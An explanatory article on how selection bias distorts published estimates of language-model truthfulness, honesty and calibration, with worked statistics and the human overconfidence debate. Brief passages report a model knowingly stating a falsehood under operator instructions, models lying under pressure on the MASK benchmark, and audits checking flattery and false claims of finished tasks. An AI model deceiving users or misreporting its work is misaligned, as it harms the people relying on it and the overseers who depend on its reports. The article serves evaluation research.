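# Selection bias in estimates of how honest and calibrated language models are

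## What an honesty estimate measures and who chooses the questions

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage or answer a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them to look things up. Developers and outside researchers therefore publish figures on how often a model states falsehoods, how often it asserts things it takes to be false, and how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. Each figure comes from a limited set of questions that someone chose.

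Selection bias is the error in an estimate that arises when the cases someone examines differ systematically from the cases the estimate is about. A doctor who judged influenza only by the patients on a hospital ward would think it far deadlier than it is, because people with mild cases stay at home. Estimates of a model's honesty run the same risk, and they are further complicated because "honest" covers several properties.

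### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A model is truthful if what it asserts is true, and honest if what it asserts matches what it internally takes to be true, as far as anyone can measure that. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) makes the same distinction.

A model can be wrong without lying. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Three different dates suggest that the model had no settled view to conceal, so these look like guesses, not lies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining "epistemic honesty" as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them. A model that gives a date without grounds or caveats fails that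 standard, but this is a problem of unwarranted confidence and is better described as poor calibration than as dishonesty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the opposite case, in which a model believes the truth but states something false. The model wrote that the moon landing was faked when the operator's standing instructions steered it to. In its written reasoning, it recognized that the claim was false, and it went along partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

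Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but it can still often be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval, in which a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and states its confidence that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses had a 53.8% chance of being right on average, and its average stated confidence was 53.4%. Claude Haiku 3's guesses were nearly as accurate, at 53.0%, but its average stated confidence was 79.8%.

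Factuality scores can also mislead someone who wants to compare models' honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, gave GPT-5 the highest factuality score of any model it covered, 0.76, and the lowest score on its measure of honesty, 0.14.

### How evaluators turn each property into a number

The simplest score for truthfulness is the error rate, the share of items on which the model is wrong. (An item is one question, prompt or claim on which an evaluator scores the model.) The error rate can look tolerable even when the model gets few questions right, because the model can decline to answer. Suppose it gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 50. Its error rate is 20%, but its accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right, is only 30%. Its score for "correct given attempted", the share of right answers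 among the questions it tried, is 60%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy and "correct given attempted" for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that the paper introduces.

Evaluators can also subtract p points for each wrong answer, while giving one point for a right answer and none for a refusal. If a model has probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is c − p(1 − c), which is positive only when c is greater than p/(1 + p). Without a penalty, any guess that might be right is worth making, which is why Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary right-or-wrong grading rewards bluffing. The break-even confidence is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

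The choice of scoring rule can change how models rank. AA-Omniscience is a factual benchmark that models must answer from memory. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first on the benchmark's overall index, which balances recall against invention, but 15th on its "non-hallucination rate", which reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance.

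Honesty is harder to score, since the evaluator needs access to something like a belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, handle this by looking for contradictions. Each of their 1,500 items contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The evaluators ask the model about it neutrally three times, add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer, and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. A second model reads all the replies and extracts the answer from each. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the item counts as a lie. Whether the belief is true affects only a separate accuracy score.

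Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so the method seems to measure something other than knowledge. However, its automated verdicts agreed with human labels in only 86.4% of 150 checked cases. It also counts evasive replies as not lying, which raises honesty scores considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items, for an honesty score of 73.4%, yet no model in the comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46%.

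For calibration, evaluators collect a confidence for every answer, usually by asking the model for a percentage, and sort the answers into bins: those at 50 to 60% confidence, those at 60 to 70%, and so on. Plotting the accuracy in each bin against the confidence gives the calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the curve into a single number:

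ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives 60 of 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gap is 15 percentage points in the first bin and zero in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. On LifeEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.025 and Claude Haiku 3 had an ECE of 0.267.

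ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. Across all six of their question sets, it was 9 points (88% confidence and 79% accuracy). A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. If a model was right 54% of the time and stated 54% confidence on every question, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help users tell good answers from bad. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that ECE comes from classification, where a program picks one label from a fixed list. In free text, many different strings can express the same answer, so an evaluator has to decide which ones to group together before computing accuracy.

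### The population behind the number

Even after the property and scoring rule are settled, a model's honesty can't be given a number until someone specifies which questions the number covers. In LifeEval, the task stays the same and only the difficulty changes. When the guess had to fall within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their real chance of success was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. An evaluator who had kept only the one-year questions would have correctly reported serious overconfidence on those questions, and one who had kept only the 20-year questions would have correctly reported underconfidence.

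Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 raise the same problem. On AA-Omniscience, the model's net score was about the same as that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, and higher than those of all other Claude models. On MASK, it was less honest than recent Claude models. In an automated audit, in which other models ran about 4,100 investigations of its behavior, it was "somewhat more honest" than earlier models. AA-Omniscience measures truthfulness, so its result could easily differ from the other two. But MASK and the audit both test for dishonesty, and their results were still opposite. MASK only tests whether a model asserts a falsehood under pressure, while the audit also covers flattery, misreported files and false claims to have finished a task.

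In survey statistics, the target population is the full set of items an estimate is meant to apply to, such as all the questions users ask in a month. An item's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample that the evaluator scores. A sample is representative if the evaluator draws it at random from the target population, or knows the inclusion probabilities and corrects for them.

The correction is simple when the selection probabilities are known. Suppose a month's traffic contains 9,000 routine questions and 1,000 medical ones. An auditor who cares about medicine samples 90 of the routine questions (1 in 100) and 100 of the medical ones (1 in 10), and finds 9 and 30 errors respectively. The raw error rate is 39 out of 190, or about 21%. But each sampled routine question represents 100 in the month's traffic and each medical question represents 10, so the estimated error rate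 for the whole month is (9 × 100 + 30 × 10) / 10,000, or 12%. Oversampling the medical questions doesn't bias this estimate, because the auditor knows both sampling rates and weights the errors accordingly.

Which population of questions to use depends on the purpose of the estimate. "All user turns", meaning every message people send, suits someone who wants to know how much falsehood a product produces. Common requests then get most of the weight, and many of them, such as rewriting an email, leave little room for factual error. No list of all factual questions exists to sample from, and anyone writing one would have to decide how many obscure questions to include. A hospital or a court would care about high-stakes questions, which are a small part of the traffic and may have a quite different error rate. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that leading models produced false or unsupported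 content (hallucinated) in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks.

The worst case is an extreme rather than an average, and random sampling is poor at finding extremes. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million.

### Who picks the questions

Benchmark authors want to separate good models from slightly better ones, and a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help. So they look for hard questions, and some use model answers to choose them. SimpleQA, for instance, kept a question only if at least one of four model answers to it was wrong. Other benchmarks target a known weakness. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans.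 That is a good measure of how far those models repeated popular errors, but not an estimate of how often they misled people in general. Benchmark authors also need answers they can grade, which works against the preference for hard questions in at least one respect, because it excludes vague or disputed questions, however often users ask them.

Red-teamers are people, and increasingly other models, who try to make a model fail. They try a prompt, adjust it based on the reply, try again, and keep the prompts that worked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the prompts in pre-release tests across the industry as generally a mix that evaluators chose to be difficult, severe or adversarial. Choosing prompts this way is right for finding dangerous behavior, and OpenAI still considers red-teaming necessary for rare failures. But it is a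 poor way to estimate how often a model fails, because the number of failed attempts behind each success depends on the red-teamer's skill and patience, and nobody knows how often an ordinary user would stumble on the same prompt.

Users shape the sample through both what they ask and what they report. They can only report false answers they notice, and they are likely to miss fluent falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects. They also rarely write in to say that an answer was fine. Complaints will therefore overstate the share of answers that are wrong and underrepresent the errors that are hardest to spot. What people ask also changes over time. OpenAI names this as a major concern for its method of replaying past conversations with a new model, because users may adapt to what the new model can do, and the old conversations would then no longer match the new ones.

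### Meta-analysis and publication bias

Selective evidence is a long-standing problem in medicine and psychology. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies of the same question into an overall estimate, giving more weight to the more precise results. But the analyst can include only results that researchers have made available. Publication bias is the tendency of some results, usually striking or statistically significant ones, to be published more often than others. If 100 laboratories test a useless drug, using a threshold that chance alone passes one time in 20, about five will find an effect by chance. If journals publish those five results and the other 95 go unpublished, even a careful average of the published literature will make the drug appear to have an effect.

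Statisticians have developed corrections that try to infer unpublished results from the pattern of published ones. A small study is noisy, so it needs a larger apparent effect than a big study to reach statistical significance. When small published studies report systematically larger effects than big ones, selective publication is one plausible reason, and the size of the discrepancy helps statisticians estimate how much to discount the average published effect.

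Someone auditing honesty might want to borrow these tools because published error rates are plentiful, while random samples of real use are scarce, largely because developers hold the conversations and keep them private. A method that could estimate the bias from the published figures would let an outsider correct them without seeing any conversations. Publication bias, however, affects whole studies after the results are in, whereas a benchmark author who discards easy questions selects within a study and can do so for thousands of items. The resulting benchmark is large and its error rate precise, so a meta-analysis would give it heavy weight, but its size would not remove the bias.

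## How selection changes an error rate and a calibration curve

When a benchmark author discards easy questions, the measured error rate goes up, and a little algebra gives the size of the increase. Take a target population of N items. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so that the mean of y is the true error rate, and let πᵢ be item i's inclusion probability. Each item counts in proportion to its chance of getting in, so the error rate in a large selected sample will be close to

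mean(π × y) / mean(π)

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Subtracting the true error rate from the expression above gives

selected error rate − true error rate = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

The bias in a sample's error rate is the covariance between an item's chance of inclusion and whether the model gets it wrong, divided by the average chance of inclusion. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the sample is right on average, however small it is. If wrong answers are more likely to be included, the covariance is positive and the sample overstates the error rate. Collecting twice as many items in the same way does not change the bias, because doubling every inclusion probability doubles both the covariance and the average.

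Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 of them are right. The model is perfectly calibrated at that level, with an error rate of 10%. An evaluator keeps every wrong answer and a random tenth of the right ones, which leaves 100 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Accuracy in the sample is 90 out of 190, so a calibration curve plotted from it would show 47% accuracy at 90% confidence. In the formula, the mean inclusion probability is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, the covariance is 0.1 − 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the bias in the error rate is 0.081 / 0.19, or about 43 percentage points.

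### Why a larger sample does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote this kind of bias as a product of three factors. Let R be 1 for an item that ended up in the sample and 0 for one that didn't, and let f be the share of the population in the sample. Then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of y across the population, and ρ is the correlation between R and y, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. This is the covariance formula again, with actual inclusion in place of the chance of inclusion. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample was obtained. It assumes the recorded values are right, which in an honesty audit means the grader marked the answers correctly.

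In a simple random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N in size, so it shrinks as the population grows. It need not shrink when people select themselves. Using a large survey from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump. Meng then supposed that all the pre-election polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, their combined estimate would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. An analyst who ignored the selection bias would report a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, when the correct margin was about 5. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way larger datasets make people more confident in wrong estimates.

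By the same arithmetic, a given correlation causes a larger error in a benchmark, because a benchmark covers a far smaller share of its target population. Suppose users ask 100 million questions in a month and the model gets 10% wrong, but it gets 60% wrong on a benchmark of 4,000 hard questions. Solving for ρ gives about 0.011, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation. Yet the benchmark is a worse estimate of the month's error rate than a single question drawn at random. Its squared error is 0.5², or 0.25, while the expected squared error from one random question is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

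An auditor can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every item in it has R = 1 and there are no excluded items to compare them with. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the true vote was known after the election. Nobody counts all the errors in a month of conversations, so an auditor needs outside information about how the items were selected.

The correlation also depends on both the sample and the outcome being measured. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's identity to unweighted data from a 2024 election poll, state by state. The average correlation was well above zero for Trump and very close to zero for Harris, though the respondents were the same people. Similarly, a set of questions could give a fair estimate of how often a model declines to answer but a poor estimate of how often it is wrong.

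### Weighting by the inverse of the inclusion probability

If an auditor knows the inclusion probabilities, the bias is easy to remove. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, set out the two standard estimators. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each sampled outcome by the item's inclusion probability, adds up the results and divides by the population size:

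estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sample

Item i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then contributes yᵢ/πᵢ, so its expected contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ, or yᵢ. Over the whole population, these expected contributions sum to the true number of errors. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which is useful when the population size is unknown. In the example above, each of the 100 wrong answers has a weight of 1 and each of the 90 right answers has a weight of 10. The weighted error rate is therefore 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%, which is the true rate. The correction for oversampled medical questions in the previous section is the same calculation.

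The method requires that the auditor know the inclusion probabilities and that none of them be zero. Meng is pessimistic about the first condition, since for most large datasets people at best partly understand how the data came to be included. Mistakes about small probabilities distort the estimate most. If an item had a 1% chance of inclusion but the auditor puts it at 0.2%, it counts as 500 items instead of 100.

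The second condition fails when a rule excludes some items altogether. A benchmark author who accepts only questions with one undisputed answer gives every disputed question an inclusion probability of zero. Reweighting the accepted questions can't show how the model handles the disputed ones, so the auditor has to collect some disputed questions or narrow the target population.

Sometimes a designer can arrange for both conditions to hold. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a hospital system that advises doctors to skip a laboratory test when a model can predict the result with near certainty. The easy cases then disappear from the record, so the model seems to get worse. A standard measure of how well it separated normal from abnormal results was up to 20% too low. To correct this, they withheld a random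 share of the alerts, for instance 5%, and gave each test that went ahead as a result a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The weighted estimates matched the true performance, although they became noisier as the share of withheld alerts approached zero.

### Selection by topic, by confidence and by outcome

Any selection correlated with error changes the error rate. A calibration curve can be more robust because it shows accuracy separately at each level of confidence, but whether selection changes the curve depends on what the selection was based on.

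If the evaluator chooses answers only by their stated confidence, the calibration curve doesn't change on average. Right and wrong answers given at 90% confidence, for example, have the same chance of inclusion, so their proportions stay the same on average. Summary scores do change, because they depend on how many answers fall in each bin. In the earlier worked example, the model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 and an error rate of 31% over 100 answers. An evaluator who reviewed only the 60 answers it gave at 90% confidence would get an ECE of 0.15 and an error rate of 25%. The model would look more accurate but worse calibrated, even though the point at 90% on the curve hadn't moved.

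Selecting questions by topic distorts the calibration curve if a model's accuracy at a given stated confidence varies by topic. Suppose that, when a model states 90% confidence, it is right 95% of the time on geography and 70% of the time on law. If four-fifths of users' questions at that confidence are about geography, its accuracy there is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, and it looks perfectly calibrated. On a benchmark split evenly between the two subjects, its accuracy at 90% confidence would be 82.5%. This bias can arise even if nobody looked at the model's answers when choosing the questions. It is fairly easy to correct by reweighting the two subjects if the mix of topics in the target population is known.

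Outcome-dependent selection, in which wrong answers are more likely to be included because they are wrong, changes the calibration curve directly. Corbin and colleagues also demonstrated the difference in simulations of 10,000 cases, using a model built to forecast an event with perfect calibration. When they kept mostly cases that were hard to classify, the share of correct classifications fell from 75% to 63%, but the calibration curve stayed on the diagonal. When they kept every case without the event and only half of those with it, the model appeared to overpredict the event. Weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability restored the true curve. They knew these probabilities because they had written the selection rule. In an audit of stated confidence, the forecast event is "this answer is right", so discarding right answers makes a calibrated model look overconfident.

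### A constant selection ratio shifts the log-odds

Outcome-dependent selection has one form that a single number can repair. The selection ratio, k, is how many times likelier a wrong answer is to enter the sample than a right one. Suppose it is the same at every level of confidence. If the evaluator keeps a fraction a of the right answers, the fraction of wrong answers kept is k × a. At a confidence level where the true accuracy is p, the odds that an answer in the sample is right are

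(p × a) / ((1 − p) × k × a) = (1/k) × p / (1 − p)

Selection divides the odds of being right by k for every value of p, so the whole curve moves down by ln k when the odds are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

In the example of the 1,000 answers, k is 10. The true odds are 900 to 100, or 9, and the odds in the sample are 90 to 100, or 0.9. Multiplying 0.9 by 10 gives the true odds of 9, which is an accuracy of 90%. An auditor who knew only that k lay between 5 and 20 would put the true accuracy between 82% and 95%.

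The shift is constant in log-odds but not in percentage points. For a perfectly calibrated model, selection would produce these curves:

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy in the sample, k = 2 | Accuracy in the sample, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 70% | 54% | 19% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% |

If wrong answers are 10 times as likely to be selected as correct ones, a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 51 points at 70% confidence but by only 8 points at 99%. Selection alone produces this pattern, though a reader might take it as evidence that the model judges its near-certain answers better than its less certain ones.

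Medical researchers have long used this property in case-control studies. To study a rare disease, they find as many patients with it as they can and compare them with a random sample of people without it. The sample greatly exaggerates how common the disease is, but it can still show how the odds of disease vary with, say, smoking. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the design to political scientists. One of their datasets had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, fit a logistic regression (a model in which the log-odds of an event rise or fall in a straight line with each explanatory variable), and then correct the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk. The correction subtracts

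ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s)) ]

where τ is the share of events in the population and s is their share in the sample. The other coefficients need no correction if the model has the right form.

An auditor can use this formula without knowing k in advance. If a wrong answer is the event in the example of the 1,000 answers, then τ is 10%, s is 52.6%, and the expression in the square brackets is 9 × 1.11, or 10, which is the selection ratio. King and Zeng note that τ can come from a random sample that records only the outcome. For a language model, that would mean grading some randomly chosen answers to find the overall error rate, without asking for confidence on any of them. The ratio calculated with that error rate would then correct the whole calibration curve, provided that k is constant.

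### When the selection ratio varies

The rate at which wrong answers get noticed usually varies with the model's confidence. Users may be more annoyed by a confident falsehood than by a hesitant one, and so more likely to report it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers some questions at 60% confidence and others at 90%, and the selection ratio is 5 for the first group and 20 for the second. The odds of a right answer fall from 1.5 to 0.3 at 60% confidence and from 9 to 0.45 at 90%, so accuracy in the sample is 23% and 31%. The calibration curve is too low and nearly flat, which makes the model's confidence seem almost useless for predicting accuracy.

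A single ratio can't correct this curve at every confidence level. If the auditor assumes a ratio of 10 throughout, the corrected accuracies are 75% at 60% confidence and 82% at 90%. The model then looks underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%, although neither is true.

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) gives the general rule for odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds ratio in the sample equals the true one multiplied by an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of the outcome on selection differs between the groups. This term is 1 if selection depends only on the outcome or only on the group. In the example, the true odds of being right are 9 / 1.5, or 6, times as high at 90% confidence as at 60%. The selection ratios at these two confidence levels differ by a factor of four, so the odds ratio in the sample is only 6 / 4, or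 1.5.

The same thing happens with topics and with models. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on both medicine and sport, but specialists check the medical answers, so the selection ratio is 20 for medicine and 5 for sport. The sample will show 31% accuracy on medicine and 64% on sport. Similarly, if two models are both right 90% of the time but the selection ratio is 10 for one and 3 for the other, the first will score 47% and the second 75%. A ranking can therefore come entirely from the choice of whose mistakes to look for. An auditor who knew the ratio for each topic or model could correct each score separately.

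King and Zeng describe how the ratio can vary in a study without the researcher noticing. A researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients differ from the comparison group in having cancer, but also in having sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests. An auditor who took false answers from user complaints and true ones from a random sample of conversations would make a similar mistake, since the false answers would overrepresent subjects that users know well enough to spot an error. King and Zeng suggest, as one solution, drawing the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy. An auditor could similarly take the true answers from those that users had questioned, though the results would then apply only to questioned answers.

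Even with a constant ratio, selection can mislead someone who summarizes the data with the wrong model. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) gives an example in which the effect of eating oatmeal on an outcome depends on family history, but the regression leaves this dependence out. On a large sample from the full population, the regression gives an odds ratio of about 4.0 for oatmeal. On a case-control sample, it gives about 0.44, so the apparent effect reverses, because selection changed which part of the badly fitting model mattered most. Correcting each bin of a calibration curve separately avoids this problem because it assumes no shape for the curve. An auditor who prefers a smooth line can weight the answers by inverse inclusion probabilities, which King and Zeng describe as more robust when the model has the wrong form.

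### Filtered questions and regression to the mean

So far the evaluator has scored the same answers they selected. A benchmark author usually selects questions, and other people then collect new answers to them. Suppose an author writes 1,000 questions, has a model answer each one four times, and keeps a question only if at least one of the four answers is wrong, much as Wei and colleagues did for SimpleQA. Each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong on the easy half of the questions and a 50% chance on the hard half, so the true error rate over all 1,000 questions is 27.5%.

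An easy question survives the filter with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, and a hard one with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the four answers are independent of one another, the expected results are:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Questions kept | 93 | 469 | 562 |
| True error rate, all questions written | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Error rate on the answers used for filtering | 27% | 53% | 49% |
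| Error rate on fresh answers to the kept questions | 5% | 50% | 43% |

The original answers give an error rate of 49% because the author keeps every question that received a wrong answer and removes many right answers by discarding other questions. The kept questions have about 2,246 answers, including all 1,100 wrong ones. When the model answers the kept questions again, its error rate drops to 43%, though neither the questions nor the model has changed.

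This drop is regression to the mean. When cases are selected for an extreme result that was partly luck, a second measurement tends to be less extreme because the luck doesn't carry over. Most of the 93 easy questions were kept because of one unlucky answer, and on a second attempt the model is wrong on them 5% of the time, as before. Fresh answers remove only the bias due to luck. The other 15 points remain because 83% of the kept questions are hard, compared with 50% of those written.

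Fresh answers remove more of the selection bias when the model's errors are more random. If every question had the same 27.5% chance of a wrong answer, the filter would raise the error rate to 38% on the original answers, and fresh answers would bring it back to 27.5%. If the model always got the same 27.5% of questions wrong, the filter would keep only those questions, and the error rate would be 100% on both the original and the fresh answers.

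Fresh answers can correct the calibration curve more fully than the error rate. Suppose the model states 95% confidence on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, and these match its true accuracy. On the answers used for filtering, its accuracy is 73% and 47%, so it looks very overconfident on the easy questions and slightly overconfident on the hard ones. The selection ratio is about 7 for easy questions and 1.1 for hard ones, because a right answer survives only if at least one of the other three is wrong. On fresh answers, accuracy returns to 95% and 50%, and the curve is correct even though the overall error rate is still too high. The curve recovers because the model's confidence captures everything that made some questions likelier to survive. If the model couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones and stated 72.5% confidence on all of them, it would be calibrated on the full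 set but right only 57% of the time on fresh answers to the kept questions, so it would look 15 points overconfident.

Luck can also make a calibrated judge look overconfident when nobody discards any questions. The hard-easy effect is the finding that people look more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed that a judge whose confidence is exactly right on every item would almost always show this effect too. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and says so. If it gets 14 right on one set of 20 questions and 18 on another, the first set will look harder, and the model will look 10 points overconfident on that set and 10 points underconfident on the other. Adding random noise to the judge's stated confidence makes little difference. Merkle calculated that when the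 true chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect is certain to appear as long as the variance of the noise is below 0.167. Estimates for real people are between 0.015 and 0.03. An author who scored many small sets and published the ones with the lowest accuracy would therefore report overconfidence in a model that had none.

The bias reverses when people select for success. Developers often try several setups of a model on a benchmark and report the best score, which is probably partly luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores reported this way were consistently too high in experiments with 11 models on mathematics and law questions.

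In practice, the change in the mix of questions can matter much more than luck. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used the results of a pool of models to choose 1,696 questions from a set of 2,665. The pool's average accuracy was 73.2% on the full set and 57.9% on the chosen questions. Qwen3.8-27B, which had played no part in the selection, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the chosen questions, a fall of 13.0 points compared with 15.3 for the pool. If luck in the pool's answers had caused most of the pool's fall, Qwen's accuracy should have fallen much less. The questions that were hard for the pool were evidently hard for Qwen too, so testing a new model removed little of the bias.

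## Experiments on people: does overconfidence vanish when questions are sampled at random?

In the 1990s, psychologists argued over whether people are overconfident or only looked that way because experimenters chose tricky questions. The usual experiment used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. People picked an answer and stated their confidence in it, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Their average confidence was usually higher than their accuracy. Warnings and rewards made little difference, and many psychologists concluded that overconfidence came from how people think. One explanation was that people who have settled on an answer search their memory mainly for evidence that supports it.

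Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people appear overconfident because of how the questions are chosen. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger can use a clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, when only one city of a pair had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. A person who has learned this pattern will choose the city with the team, feel about 90% sure, and be right about 90% of the time over all such pairs. But someone who writes questions to test people's limits will favor pairs for which the clue is misleading. A person answering those questions reasons just as well and feels just as sure, but is right less often.

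Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong, which makes it a good quiz question, while nobody would bother to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of confidence in general knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined population.

### The German city experiments

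The experimenters listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and formed all 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz said which city in each pair was larger and how confident they were. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and a fresh draw of 21 cities. This time the experimenters explicitly told the students that the percentage of answers they got right at each confidence level should match that level.

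| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| First experiment, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence almost disappeared on average, but the calibration curve still didn't lie on the diagonal. In the first experiment, students who said they were 100% sure were right 72.4% of the time on general knowledge questions and 90.8% of the time on the random city pairs. Underconfidence at the lower end of the scale canceled out this remaining overconfidence.

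The students also seem to have expected trick questions. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge set they underestimated their score by only about one answer on average, although their confidence in individual answers was far too high. On the random city pairs they underestimated it by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people judge their total score by how they have done on past quizzes, which tend to have tricky questions.

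The two sets covered different subjects, which might have explained the difference. To check, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and overconfidence returned. They concluded that overconfidence depended on how the questions were selected, not on their subject. However, they had picked these city questions by how many students got them wrong, and such outcome-dependent selection makes even a perfectly calibrated judge look overconfident. The filter for SimpleQA, a benchmark on which language models are also overconfident, used models' wrong answers in much the same way. The check rules out subject matter as the cause, but it can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because it changed both.

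Peter Juslin independently published a similar finding in 1994. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) summarized the early studies in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. They reported that bias was close to zero on randomly sampled questions, of which people got 70 to 80% right.

### Were the random questions simply easier?

The hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty, was a rival explanation. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky pointed out that the students in the first German experiment had got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so difficulty alone might explain the whole result. They also ran their own test, asking which of two American states had the larger population (68% accuracy), the higher voting rate (51%) or the higher level of education (49%). They reported overconfidence even though nobody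 had picked the pairs to be misleading.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, used this result against Gigerenzer. They accepted that deliberately choosing hard or surprising questions "can produce spurious overconfidence", but denied that random sampling was enough to remove it. They also cited overconfidence in medical diagnoses, bridge tournaments and recession forecasts, where no experimenter had selected tricky cases.

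However, Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by David Ronis and Frank Yates in which people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of basketball games. People were more overconfident about general knowledge, even though the basketball predictions were harder. Nobody can choose future games for their surprising results, so one would expect this result if selection mattered more than difficulty.

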